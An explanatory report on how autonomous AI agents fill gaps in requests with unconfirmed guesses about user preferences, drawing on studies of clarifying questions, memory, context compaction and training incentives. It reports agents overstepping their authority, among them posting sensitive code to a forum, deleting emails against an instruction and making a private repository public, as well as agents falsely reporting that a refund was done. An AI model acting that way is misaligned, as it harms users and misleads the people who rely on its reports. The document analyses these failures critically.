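# Unverified assumptions about user preferences in autonomous AI agents, and the silent failures they cause

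## What is an unverified preference assumption?

An unverified preference assumption is a guess about what a user wants that an AI agent acts on without the user having stated or confirmed it. Nobody who hands over a task spells out everything that matters to them, so whoever carries it out has to guess the rest. Human assistants do this routinely, and most of their guesses are harmless. A wrong guess becomes a problem when the agent reports that the task is done, because the user then has no particular reason to check.

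Suppose a manager types, "Book a restaurant for the team dinner on Thursday." The agent finds a well-reviewed steakhouse with a free table, pays a non-refundable $200 deposit and sends back a confirmation with the day, the address and a booking number. The confirmation looks perfect and everything in it is true, but two of the guests are vegetarian. Each step was a reasonable way to carry out the request as typed, but the manager had neither asked for a steakhouse nor ruled one out.

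### Agents and harnesses

In this report, an agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with little or no human input. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes the model alone as a function that maps a context, such as text or images, to an output. The model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for agents that write and run code. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to an API (an interface that lets one program make requests of another). The software around the model executes the proposal and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the turn is over. For the dinner, the agent might run a search, read three menus, check for free tables, fill in a booking form and pay. At any point, it can keep acting, ask for information, check its progress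 or stop.

The harness is the software around the model. It runs tool calls, sets permissions and determines whether the model can ask the user a question. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four things a harness must supply during a task: the agent loop, an interface to the tools, control mechanisms such as limits and verification, and context management, which controls what enters and leaves the text the model can see.

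If context management drops the message in which the manager mentioned a budget, the model has to guess or ask about something the manager thinks is settled. Permissions also matter because they determine which actions the agent may take "without asking" (*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, 2026). According to Ji and colleagues, coding tools offer settings that range from confirming every action, through automatic approval of low-risk edits, to full autonomy. Ji and colleagues also saw the same model ask the user questions far more often in one harness than in another, so saying that a model guesses is incomplete without naming the harness.

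### Why every request leaves gaps

A gap is a point that a request leaves open and that affects what the right result is. In the dinner request, the budget is a gap. A request with at least one gap is underspecified, and in practice nearly all the requests people type are underspecified.

In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) explain why agents receive incomplete or ambiguous goals by comparing natural language with the formal languages of classical planning, an older branch of AI. Users of those languages wrote a goal as logical conditions that had to hold at the end. Such goals were exact, but they were unnatural to write, and the languages could express much less than ordinary speech. Anyone can state a goal in natural language, but the statement is incomplete or ambiguous. Earlier voice assistants mostly avoided this problem because a command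 like setting an alarm for 8 am called for only a few fixed actions. An agent receives a much broader intent and has to work out the steps. Bansal and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an agent that mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books scenic flights with layovers and a resort far from the meeting.

People can make short requests because they share what psychologists call common ground, the mutual knowledge and assumptions that two people build up as they talk. An agent that first works with the team on Tuesday afternoon lacks the common ground that a human assistant has built up over five years, so it doesn't know about the two vegetarians.

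Some gaps exist because the user thought the point too obvious to mention. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of someone in a medical appointment who asks for "Do Not Disturb" but may still want calls from emergency contacts. Other gaps exist because the user has no view yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that people may form a preference only during the conversation, as they learn about the options. In that case, an agent can't learn the preference by asking early, because it doesn't exist yet. For example, the manager may have no opinion about noise until a karaoke bar appears on the shortlist.

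*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of what people leave out of their requests. It uses two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues compared the first and last wordings of questions that a researcher had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained information the first lacked. Of those 176, 45% had been missing the scope of the question (such as a period or place), 37% the precise terminology, and 33% a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. The sample is tiny, and because it includes only reworded questions, it can't show how often requests in general leave something out. It is still useful as a picture of what goes missing,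 and preferences make up a good part of that.

### Facts, authority and preferences

Gaps differ in what it takes to close them. Some concern a fact that the agent can look up. Some concern authority, that is, what the agent may do, and these close only when somebody entitled to give permission gives it. The rest are preferences, which only the user's own wishes can settle, however long the agent searches. The dinner request contains all of them:

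| Kind of gap | Open points in the dinner request | What closes them |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Which date "Thursday" means; who is on the team; which restaurants have a table; any dietary needs on record | The calendar, the staff list, a booking site, old emails |
| Authority | Whether the agent may pay a deposit, from which card, up to what sum, and on non-refundable terms | Permission from the manager, or company rules |
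| Preference | Cuisine; price level; hour; quiet or lively; how far from the office | The manager's word |

The vegetarians are an awkward case because they involve both a fact and a preference. Two guests eat no meat, and a careful agent might find this fact in an email thread about last year's party. If nobody wrote it down, the agent has to ask. How to accommodate those guests depends on the host's preference. One host is content with a single meatless main course, while another wants the vegetarians to have several dishes to choose from.

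*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) similarly distinguishes missing facts from unresolved choices, but it counts an order number as a fact even when only the user has it. This classification is sensible, and it means that agents need to ask the user for some facts too. Inventing a fact is still less risky than inventing a preference, because an agent that makes up an order number will probably run into an error, while a booking site won't return one if the agent makes up a preference for steak.

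Assumptions about authority need their own category because a user can want a result without permitting every step an agent might take to get it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) builds a benchmark on this distinction, testing whether agents stay within the scope their users granted. In one of the cases behind it, recounted in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), an agent with permission to consult a developer forum about a compilation error posted a reply there under the user's account, including sensitive code. The user presumably wanted the error fixed, but that did not authorise the post. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, traces such cases to a mismatch between the everyday language in which people authorise tasks and the operation-by-operation permissions that systems define. "Book a restaurant"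 plausibly includes permission to reserve a table, but it does not clearly include permission to pay a non-refundable $200 deposit, so the steakhouse deposit rests on a guess about authority as well as one about taste.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts gaps differently, first into goal, context and constraint, and then into ambiguous and missing. "Thursday" is ambiguous if it could mean this week or next, whereas the cuisine is missing. The constraint category covers much of what belongs to authority, and the context category is largely factual, but a preference can fall into any of the three. A result about "missing context" is therefore not necessarily about preferences.

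Inferring a preference from the user's past behavior is good practice, but it is still guessing, only with better evidence. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate a phone, distinguishes between details an agent can infer from the user's activity history and details it can only ask for, such as the circumstances of the present occasion. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an agent looking for papers by "Peter Clark", a common name, could pick the one the user has cited before. If the manager booked steakhouses for the last three dinners, that is evidence for choosing a fourth, but the agent can't learn from those bookings who has joined the team since.

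A preference assumption is the choice an agent makes when a task leaves open something that only the user's wishes can settle. The assumption is unverified if the agent acts on it although the user has neither stated nor confirmed the preference *for this task*. A preference that the agent infers from history therefore remains unverified, even when it is very likely right.

### What an agent can do about a gap

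Faced with a gap, an agent has four options:

- It can ask a clarifying question before it acts: "Does anyone have dietary needs?"
- It can state an assumption and proceed: "I have assumed that everyone eats meat."
- It can proceed without stating the assumption, as the agent in the example did.
- It can leave that part undone, for instance by sending a shortlist and booking nothing.

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) presents the closest published scheme, derived from 408 recorded runs of eight models on everyday tasks. It has five labels because it separates agents that ask and wait from agents that ask while delivering an answer. If that answer names the value it rests on, it works much like a stated assumption with a question attached. The scheme's label for omission is narrower than the fourth option above, since it covers only agents that drop part of the request without explanation.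 It excludes an agent that reserves the table and tells the manager that the deposit is still unpaid, which is a far more helpful way to leave something undone. Model families vary a good deal in which option they tend to choose.

An unstated assumption is visible only in what the agent does. Song and colleagues describe a traveller who relies on public transport and books accommodation around an agent's itinerary, then discovers that the plan requires a car. The traveller cannot tell from the itinerary alone whether the agent noticed that it lacked a transport preference and chose one, or never noticed. Wen and colleagues found both behaviours in their research agents.

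It also matters when an agent states its assumption. If the agent writes "I have assumed that everyone eats meat" before it pays, the manager can correct the assumption first. If it discloses this only in the last line of the confirmation, it is still being honest, but it has already paid, and the manager has until Thursday to find somewhere else.

### Silent failure

In the sense that applies to the steakhouse, a silent failure is a result that differs from what the user wanted, even though the agent reports the task as done and no check flags a problem. A wrong booking that comes with a warning is not a silent failure, and neither is an unstated guess that happens to please everyone.

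Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes a related failure called false success, in which an agent claims an action that never took place. In one example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it. This also meets both conditions, but anyone who compares the claim with the database will catch the missing refund. The same check would not catch the steakhouse error, because the table exists and the restaurant has the deposit. Finding that error requires comparing the booking with what the manager wanted, which is not recorded in any database.

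Other authors use "silent failure" for different things, which makes the literature easy to misread. One common use is for tools that go wrong without reporting an error. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, describe a catalogue whose documentation misnames a search filter. When an agent asks how many samples match two conditions, the API ignores the misnamed one and returns a well-formed number with a success status code. They found faults of this general type in 11 of 15 public research APIs. *SilentProbe* (2026) records a run in which a model removed the filter from its own query after two failed searches and received 42,619,384 unfiltered rows.

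Faults like these can lead the agent to report a wrong answer with confidence, so the user may be no better off than the manager. But the cause is a bad tool result, and further queries can reveal it. Dip and colleagues have the harness check that the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that do not equals the count without the condition, which must be true for any correct API. An assumption about a user's taste in restaurants can't be checked this way because there is no such identity to test.

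Ji and colleagues use the phrase in yet another sense, for an agent that stops and leaves the task "neither done nor asked". Such an agent has not guessed anything or claimed success.

An unverified preference assumption also differs from a broken instruction. SmarterArticles reports that on 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it to take no action until she said so. It began deleting messages anyway, apparently because the instruction had dropped out of its working memory. Yue had already stated her preference, so the agent broke an instruction. A failure counts as a broken instruction whenever the user stated the preference, even if the harness no longer shows it to the model.

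## How does an agent fill the gaps in a request?

An agent usually closes a gap on the way to doing the task, and often nothing in its output marks the moment. For the team dinner, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The agent reads the request along with everything else the harness puts in front of the model, such as standing instructions, notes about the user, open files and a list of tools.
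2. It infers a likely value for each gap. "Team dinner" suggests an evening table, a mid-priced restaurant and guests who eat meat.
3. It binds the guess to a concrete object or parameter. A vague idea of what the team would enjoy becomes the word "steakhouse" in a search call.
4. It acts on that parameter by searching, comparing and paying.
5. From then on, it treats the value as given.

These steps may not be separate inside the model. It can go straight from the request to "steakhouse" without ever representing the cuisine as an open question. Any remaining doubt disappears at binding. Before the search call, the model may lean towards one cuisine while giving some weight to others, but the call contains only one, and few booking forms let the agent mark a choice as uncertain.

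One early guess then determines most of what follows. Suppose the search returns twelve steakhouses. The agent compares their ratings and prices, drops those without a table on Thursday and takes the best of the rest. It bases each of these choices on real data, but it never considers a Lebanese restaurant with ten meatless dishes, because the search didn't return it. If the agent checks the booking against the request at the end, it will find that they match.

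### Acting as if the guess were certain

Write r for the request, c for the context the model can see, and p for a possible preference. Let U(a, p) stand for how well an action a serves a user whose preference is p. An agent that fills gaps silently behaves as if it first picked the most probable preference, g:

g = arg max over p of P(p | r, c)

and then chose the best action for a user who certainly has that preference:

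a = arg max over a of U(a, g)

The probability of g has dropped out of the second line, so the agent does the same thing whether its guess was 99% likely or 51% likely. A more careful agent would keep every candidate in play and weight each by its probability:

a = arg max over a of Σ P(p | r, c) · U(a, p), summed over p

Suppose an agent is choosing a restaurant for a team, and there is an 80% chance that everyone on the team eats meat. A steakhouse is worth 10 points if they all do and −30 if somebody doesn't, while a restaurant with a mixed menu is worth 8 either way. If the agent treats the likelier case as certain, it compares 10 with 8 and books the steakhouse. Weighted by probability, the steakhouse is worth only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so the mixed menu is the better choice. With these point values, the steakhouse is better only if the agent is more than 95% sure that everyone eats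 meat.

The chance of at least one wrong guess also grows with the number of gaps. If a request has five gaps and the agent has an independent 80% chance of guessing each one correctly, it gets all five right only about a third of the time.

This account only describes behaviour, and a language model need not compute any of these quantities. When a task has a precise formal description, researchers can deal with unstated wishes explicitly. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model made up of states, actions and the chances of moving from one state to another. It considers a user who leaves a requirement unsaid because they wrongly believe that any way of doing the task will meet it. The manager might expect whoever books the table to talk to the restaurant's staff, who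 would ask about diets, but an online form may have no field for them. The system looks for bottleneck states, which routes to the goal have to pass through, and treats them as possible unstated requirements. It then asks the fewest questions needed to find a plan guaranteed to achieve the underlying goal. That guarantee depends on an explicit model of the task, which an agent with one sentence about a dinner does not have.

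### The learned prior

When the context says little, P(p | r, c) comes mostly from the learned prior, which is what the model learned in training to treat as typical. Relying on typical values is useful because they are often right. But a value that suits the typical person may not suit a group. Most diners eat meat, but if one in ten doesn't, a party of eight has a 57% chance of including at least one person who doesn't.

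The most direct evidence that agents fall back on their prior comes from Underspec-DR, the test framework that Wen and colleagues built from their researchers' reworded questions and published in October 2026. Those researchers had most often left out scope, exact terminology and preferences, so GPT-5.4 mini rewrote complete questions from three research benchmarks to remove the scope, remove the preferences, replace exact terms with generic words, or do all three. Two of the researchers checked the rewrites by hand. They also rewrote the final questions from their own logs the same way and asked GPT-4o to tell the results from the real first attempts. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, only slightly better than chance, so the rewrites look fairly natural.

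Three deep research agents answered both versions of each question. DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi-DR are fairly small models trained specifically for this work, while the third agent was GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored every answer against the *complete* question, so the scores show how well an agent met a need that it could see only in part. These are the averages on ResearchQA, the largest of the benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1:

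| Agent | Complete question | No preferences | No scope | No exact terms | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

With everything removed, scores fell by 60–65% on this benchmark and by 26–53% on the other two. Some drop is inevitable, since no agent can reliably meet a requirement it can't see.

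Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany, barely changed. With everything removed, it went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. (Tongyi-DR doesn't give explicit citations.) These levels aren't high, but a reader who checked the sources would have found the answers to the vague questions about as well supported as the others, even though they answered a different question. In one example, the complete question was about using tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood or bleed in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

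An agent relying on its prior can also guess right. When the rewritten request replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent", DR Tulu still discussed sodium hydroxide and zeolites, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

To find the source of the guesses, Wen and colleagues traced the words in each search query to the user's question, earlier searches or retrieved documents. As questions lost detail, the share of words from the user fell, and in most cases the share that matched none of these sources rose. Those unmatched words presumably came from the model itself. Part of the shift may be mechanical, because a less detailed question has fewer specific words to reuse. But that doesn't explain where the replacement words came from, and the agents weren't taking more of them from the documents they retrieved.

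Removing preferences alone made a significant difference in only four of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, whereas removing scope or exact terms did in seven. Removing preferences also didn't significantly change where the search words came from. Wen and colleagues conclude that users should put their effort into scope and terminology. That is reasonable advice for research questions, but I would hesitate to extend it to tasks like choosing a restaurant. Only 150 of the benchmark questions stated a preference that could be removed, against 477 with a scope, so the test had less power to detect an effect. The preferences were also about things like comparison criteria and answer format, and a report that covers the right topics in a form the user didn't want may still score well on a rubric that mostly checks coverage.

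GPT-5.4 mini sorted the runs by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of having noticed a gap. Showing no sign was the most common outcome overall. Even with everything removed, GPT-5.4 asked in only 13–18% of runs, depending on the benchmark, and the other two agents asked in 2% or fewer. Surprisingly, runs with stated assumptions lost more quality than the unaware ones in three of the four conditions. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents tend to notice severe gaps, while the gaps they miss may be mild enough for a plausible guess to work. If so, the runs with stated assumptions were harder cases to begin with, and the comparison is weak evidence about whether stating an assumption helps. Testing that would require the same agent to answer the same questions with and without stating its assumptions.

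### Cues in files and surroundings

An agent also picks up hints while it works, from sources such as a calendar entry, the style of an existing file or the wording of a form. These can be better evidence than the prior because they concern this user. But they show what somebody did and rarely why. If the calendar shows that the last team dinner was at a steakhouse, whoever booked it may have chosen it for the food or because it was next to the station.

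Some cues that influence an agent's choice carry no information about what the user wants. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found that the names of a tool's options can affect which option a model picks. If a stored note mentions that the user flies economy, a model is more likely to pick a setting called "economy" in an unrelated tool because the words match.

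Reading more also doesn't necessarily lead to better guesses. In Underspec-DR, the agents retrieved more new documents when a question had lost all its details, but they didn't use more words from those documents in later searches. DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR used significantly fewer.

### Memory of earlier sessions

Many assistants keep notes about a user from past conversations and add them to later ones. In principle, these notes could give an agent the common ground that a long-serving human assistant has. If the manager had once mentioned the two vegetarians, a stored note could have kept the agent from choosing the steakhouse. But a note records what somebody said on one occasion, and the agent has to judge whether it is still true and whether it applies to the present task. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests these abilities separately. Some questions test whether an agent applies a valid preference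 only to the people and contexts it belongs to, and others test whether it uses the current preference after an update.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) studies memories that have become outdated without anyone saying so. In the paper's example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions having broken a leg. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but a commuting plan that includes it is now wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models and memory systems tested, answered only 55.2% of the questions correctly across 400 such scenarios.

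In the easier scenarios, where the old and new information concern the same thing (a home in Seattle, then a new lease in Portland), Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the old information as outdated 92% of the time when asked directly. When the user made an ordinary request whose answer depended on the change, it got 71% right. When the request was worded as if the old situation still held, it got 30% right. So a model can correctly identify a memory as outdated when asked and still act on it. Memory software often leaves the contradiction in place. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems in the test, retrieved the relevant old entry in 60.5% of cases when new evidence arrived, but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

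An agent can also apply a preference that is current but belongs to a different context. Dabas and colleagues gave eight models notes about a user's private habits and then a professional task with consequences. In one scenario, the notes describe someone who skims novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalogue into a live system. The tool offers a "quick" or a "comprehensive" check of the data, and the user's reading habits are no reason to choose the quick one. Compared with each model's choices without notes, irrelevant but neutral notes worsened 5–12% of the parameters that mattered, while notes that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift worsened 38–83%. When the models could converse freely instead of having to call a tool, they still rarely asked the user and mostly made the call straight away.

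These rates are for worst cases. Dabas and colleagues refined each scenario over several attempts, using feedback from a model that scored how far the parameters had drifted, and kept the version that produced the most drift. Some of the effect came from shared wording between the notes and the tool. When the researchers swapped in notes written for other scenarios, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4. The problem affects real tools as well as invented ones. An automated scan flagged about 10% of 6,062 publicly listed tools as susceptible, and the researchers induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one case, notes about a relaxed attitude to risk led the model to make a private code repository public, although the repository held code subject to health-privacy rules.

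Memory software can make this worse. Dabas and colleagues found that these systems frequently drop the personal context of a preference and store the preference as a general directive. For example, "likes a quick lunch on workdays" could become "prefers fast service", and the agent might then book a team dinner at a restaurant that needs the table back by eight.

Results for chat assistants without tools are similar. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions where memories from one part of a user's life had no bearing on another. The median failure rate was 53%, again on examples chosen because they tend to trigger the failure. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem over-personalisation. Adding memory to a model lowered its score on that test by 26–61%. About half of the test measures repetitiveness, which has little to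 do with wrong preferences, but the effect is clear on the questions unrelated to the user's profile. On those, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and 48.2 with Mem0, a widely used memory system.

Hu and colleagues trace the problem partly to retrieval. The memory systems returned entries even when they held nothing relevant, and the models then gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention, relative to its length, as the user's question. Filtering the memories helped somewhat, but it often reduced useful personalisation. An agent that ignored memory would avoid these errors, but it would also forget who is vegetarian. For this reason, *BenchPreS* (2026) scores models both on applying the stored preferences that fit a situation and on suppressing those that don't, and *PairPref* (2026) tests whether a lasting preference applies in the context at hand. *How Does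 Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) also treats a remembered preference as evidence for the model to weigh before using it, which is close to what the careful agent in the formula above does.

### What a summary drops and what it adds

A model can take in only so much text at once. When a long task approaches the limit, most harnesses replace the older part of the record with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits something the user said, the model no longer has that information and fills the gap as it would any other. If it fills the gap wrongly, the user sees a broken instruction, as Summer Yue did.

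In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on Yue's case. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction. In a broader test with several summarising models, the summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. They tended to keep preferences more often than other types, but the highest rate for preferences was 36%.

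*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. In 44 real coding sessions, the summaries preserved 81% of what users had asked for. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Wang and colleagues relied mostly on open-weight models and planted their constraints in histories of about 100,000 tokens (word fragments), many of them stitched together from separate conversations. Salle and colleagues examined sessions from Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, and the largest group of constraints, a little over a third, described what to build. For people who use current coding tools, 81% is probably the better guide, though 44 sessions is a small sample.

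The loss rate also varied by type of request. The summaries lost 6% of the requests about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover the first type from the half-built product in its files, while a wish about how to do the work may exist only in the conversation. In their experiments, the models dropped some constraints and preferences even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for those that should persist. For the dinner, a summary might well keep "table for eight on Thursday" and lose "don't pay anything up front".

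Agents also introduce guesses when they summarize their own work. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, studied the summaries GPT-5.6 Luna wrote to compact its work on a set of simulated app tasks. Up to 68% of the entries in the summaries' to-do sections had no source in the apps' output or in an earlier summary. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary changed this to an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

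Of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen could analyse, 29 failed on an action that carried out a specific entry in a summary. In 22 of those runs, nothing the apps had returned supported the entry, and in three more the entry contradicted what they had returned. The failures cluster in ten scenarios, so the effective sample is smaller. When a summary lists "book the steakhouse" next to "table for eight", the two look equally settled. Unless the harness records where each entry came from, the agent cannot tell that the manager asked for only one of them.

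## Why do agents guess when they could ask?

The agent booked the steakhouse without first asking the manager, "Does anyone have dietary needs?" It may not have noticed that it lacked this information. It may have noticed and gone ahead anyway, because its training rewarded finished work or never included a user who could answer. Or the harness may have given it no way to ask.

The evidence best fits a combination of these explanations. Models don't reliably detect when information is missing, and little in their training or testing rewards them for acting on it when they do. Several papers attribute the guessing to training in particular, but mostly as conjecture.

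### Noticing a gap

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models that recognise an ambiguous question also ask about it. They drew 1,000 real search queries from the AmbigQA dataset. Human annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous. A typical example is "Who played Annie?", because the answer depends on which film version the person means.

Su and Cardie gave the questions to ten models in two ways. In one test, they asked the model to answer directly, and a judge model (GPT-5 nano) recorded whether the reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In the other, they asked the model to say whether the question was ambiguous. These are the results for six of the models, without any supporting documents:

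| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

Nine of the ten models recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, yet none asked for clarification on more than 5% of them. Refusals were just as rare, so the models nearly always answered. Su and Cardie describe this as knowing but not showing.

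The models were not much better than chance at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, though. Most of them also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous. Averaging each model's accuracy on the two kinds of question gives scores between 51% and 62%, where chance would give 50%. This may be partly because the prompt counted a question as ambiguous if it could refer to different time periods or contexts, and a great many questions could. The few models that did ask also chose poorly which questions to ask about. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B both asked about clear questions slightly more often than about ambiguous ones.

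Supporting documents made the models more accurate but even less likely to ask. With relevant Wikipedia passages in view, average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and GPT-4o recognised only 62% of them as ambiguous, down from 80%. Su and Cardie suspect that the models take the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. This is a problem if agents do the same, because they spend much of their time retrieving information. For example, reading three menus could make the agent less likely to ask about the guests, even though the menus contain no information about them.

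These rates don't carry over directly to current agents because the models were all at least a year old when the paper appeared, the task was answering trivia, and an instruction to answer directly discourages questions by itself. The gap between the two tests is more informative than the exact percentages.

Even a model that notices one gap may miss others. Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* reports that models rarely mistook an incomplete logic problem for a complete one, but tended to underestimate how much was missing, and their estimates got worse as more variables were hidden. An agent like this might ask which Thursday the manager means but never ask about the diets. Models may also look for the wrong kind of gap. When Su and Cardie's models correctly flagged a question, they cited shared names more often than people did and missing scope less often. The researchers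 in Wen and colleagues' logs left out scope more often than anything else.

Wen and colleagues' agents appeared to recognise missing information even less often. On the ResearchQA questions with all the details removed, GPT-5.4 showed no sign of recognising a gap in 74% of runs, DR Tulu in 87% and Tongyi-DR in 93%. These labels took into account the agent's written reasoning as well as its answer, and they closely matched human judgement on a sample of 192 responses. But a model can represent ambiguity internally without mentioning it. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) could detect ambiguity from a small number of neurons while the model was still processing the question. This doesn't prove that the model uses the signal when it generates text.

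In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), Herlihy, Neville and colleagues simulated users who wanted recommendations but revealed only some of their requirements. A system message telling the chatbot to ask itself whether it had enough information and respond accordingly had little effect on its behavior. When another message told it to ask about important factors the user hadn't specified and otherwise to answer, it mostly asked questions when a request was very vague and answered directly when the request was complete. So the chatbot could tell vague requests from complete ones well enough to act on the difference, but it needed an explicit instruction to ask.

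### How raters and graders treat questions

To train a chat model, developers commonly have raters read a conversation and choose the better of two next replies. A reward model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the chat model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters favour guessing because a complete answer looks useful immediately, even if it presumes something about the user, while a question helps only after the user replies. Herlihy and colleagues make the same conjecture and add that raters often can't tell what the original user wanted. In their simulation of film recommendations, a reply that asked questions scored nothing in the first turn because it recommended no films. By the second turn it had done better than a direct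 answer, especially for the vaguest requests, but a rater who judged only the first turn would have missed this benefit. Su and Cardie also attribute their result to rewards, but they didn't test that explanation.

The relevant measurements date from 2023 and 2024. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) examined UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and found questions in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. However, the dataset's preferences are synthetic, and the count included all questions, not only clarifying ones.

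Shaikh and colleagues then trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on these preferences and had it play the supporter in emotional-support conversations. The longer it trained, the less its clarifying questions coincided with the points where human supporters had asked theirs. It asked almost none to begin with, so the number didn't clearly fall. Shaikh and colleagues also checked Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on *human* feedback. In those, clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements together became 7% less frequent on average with one training method and 12% with another. This is closer to the evidence needed, but the figures combine clarifying questions with remarks like "I see".

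Language models now do much of the grading too. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a model score replies to underspecified requests out of ten. Replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94, and replies that answered several readings of the request averaged 8.48. The higher-scoring replies weren't silent guesses, so these scores don't show that the judge prefers guessing. On WildBench, a benchmark that uses a model as judge, the researchers found six underspecified cases in which one model asked for clarification instead of answering. The reply asking for clarification lost in five of them. This sample is very small, and it came from prompts chosen for being divisive.

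More generally, these systems don't detect when a request has several good readings. In one dataset of human preferences, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of replies on which raters agreed with pairs on which they split, sometimes because the request was underspecified. The model judge picked a winner in 74% of the split pairs and 73% of the agreed ones. Standard reward models showed a similar pattern. A chat model trained on such rewards learns to commit to one reading even when people want different things.

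None of these studies directly measured how people rate a clarifying question compared with a wrong guess about their own wishes, and all of them predate the agents of 2026. Training plausibly discourages questions, but nobody outside the laboratories can tell how much of agents' current behaviour this explains.

### When nobody is there to answer

An agent can also learn to guess if no user replies during training, even when raters don't dislike questions. Wen and colleagues note that developers typically train and evaluate deep research agents on fully specified questions. The agent then has nothing worth asking about, and a run that stops with a question delivers no report.

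Some products give users no way to answer an agent's question within the same task. The version of DR Tulu used by the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study didn't support follow-up messages, so anyone unhappy with a report had to submit a new, self-contained question.

But the harness can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 asked far more often than DR Tulu on the vaguest questions in the same framework. That difference must come from the models, but they differ in both size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The harness still matters, since Ji and colleagues found that the same model asked far more often in one coding tool than in another.

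### The incentive in numbers

These conditions can make guessing the better strategy. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right result and 0 for a wrong one, and the agent guesses right with probability p.

If no user can answer, asking scores 0 and guessing scores p on average. Guessing wins even when the guess is probably wrong.

If a user can answer, and each question loses 0.1 points for the interruption, asking scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. That is higher than guessing whenever p is below 0.9.

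Both cases assume that the grader recognises a wrong guess. With an unrecorded preference, it often can't. If the grader passes a fraction f of wrong guesses, guessing scores

p + (1 − p) × f

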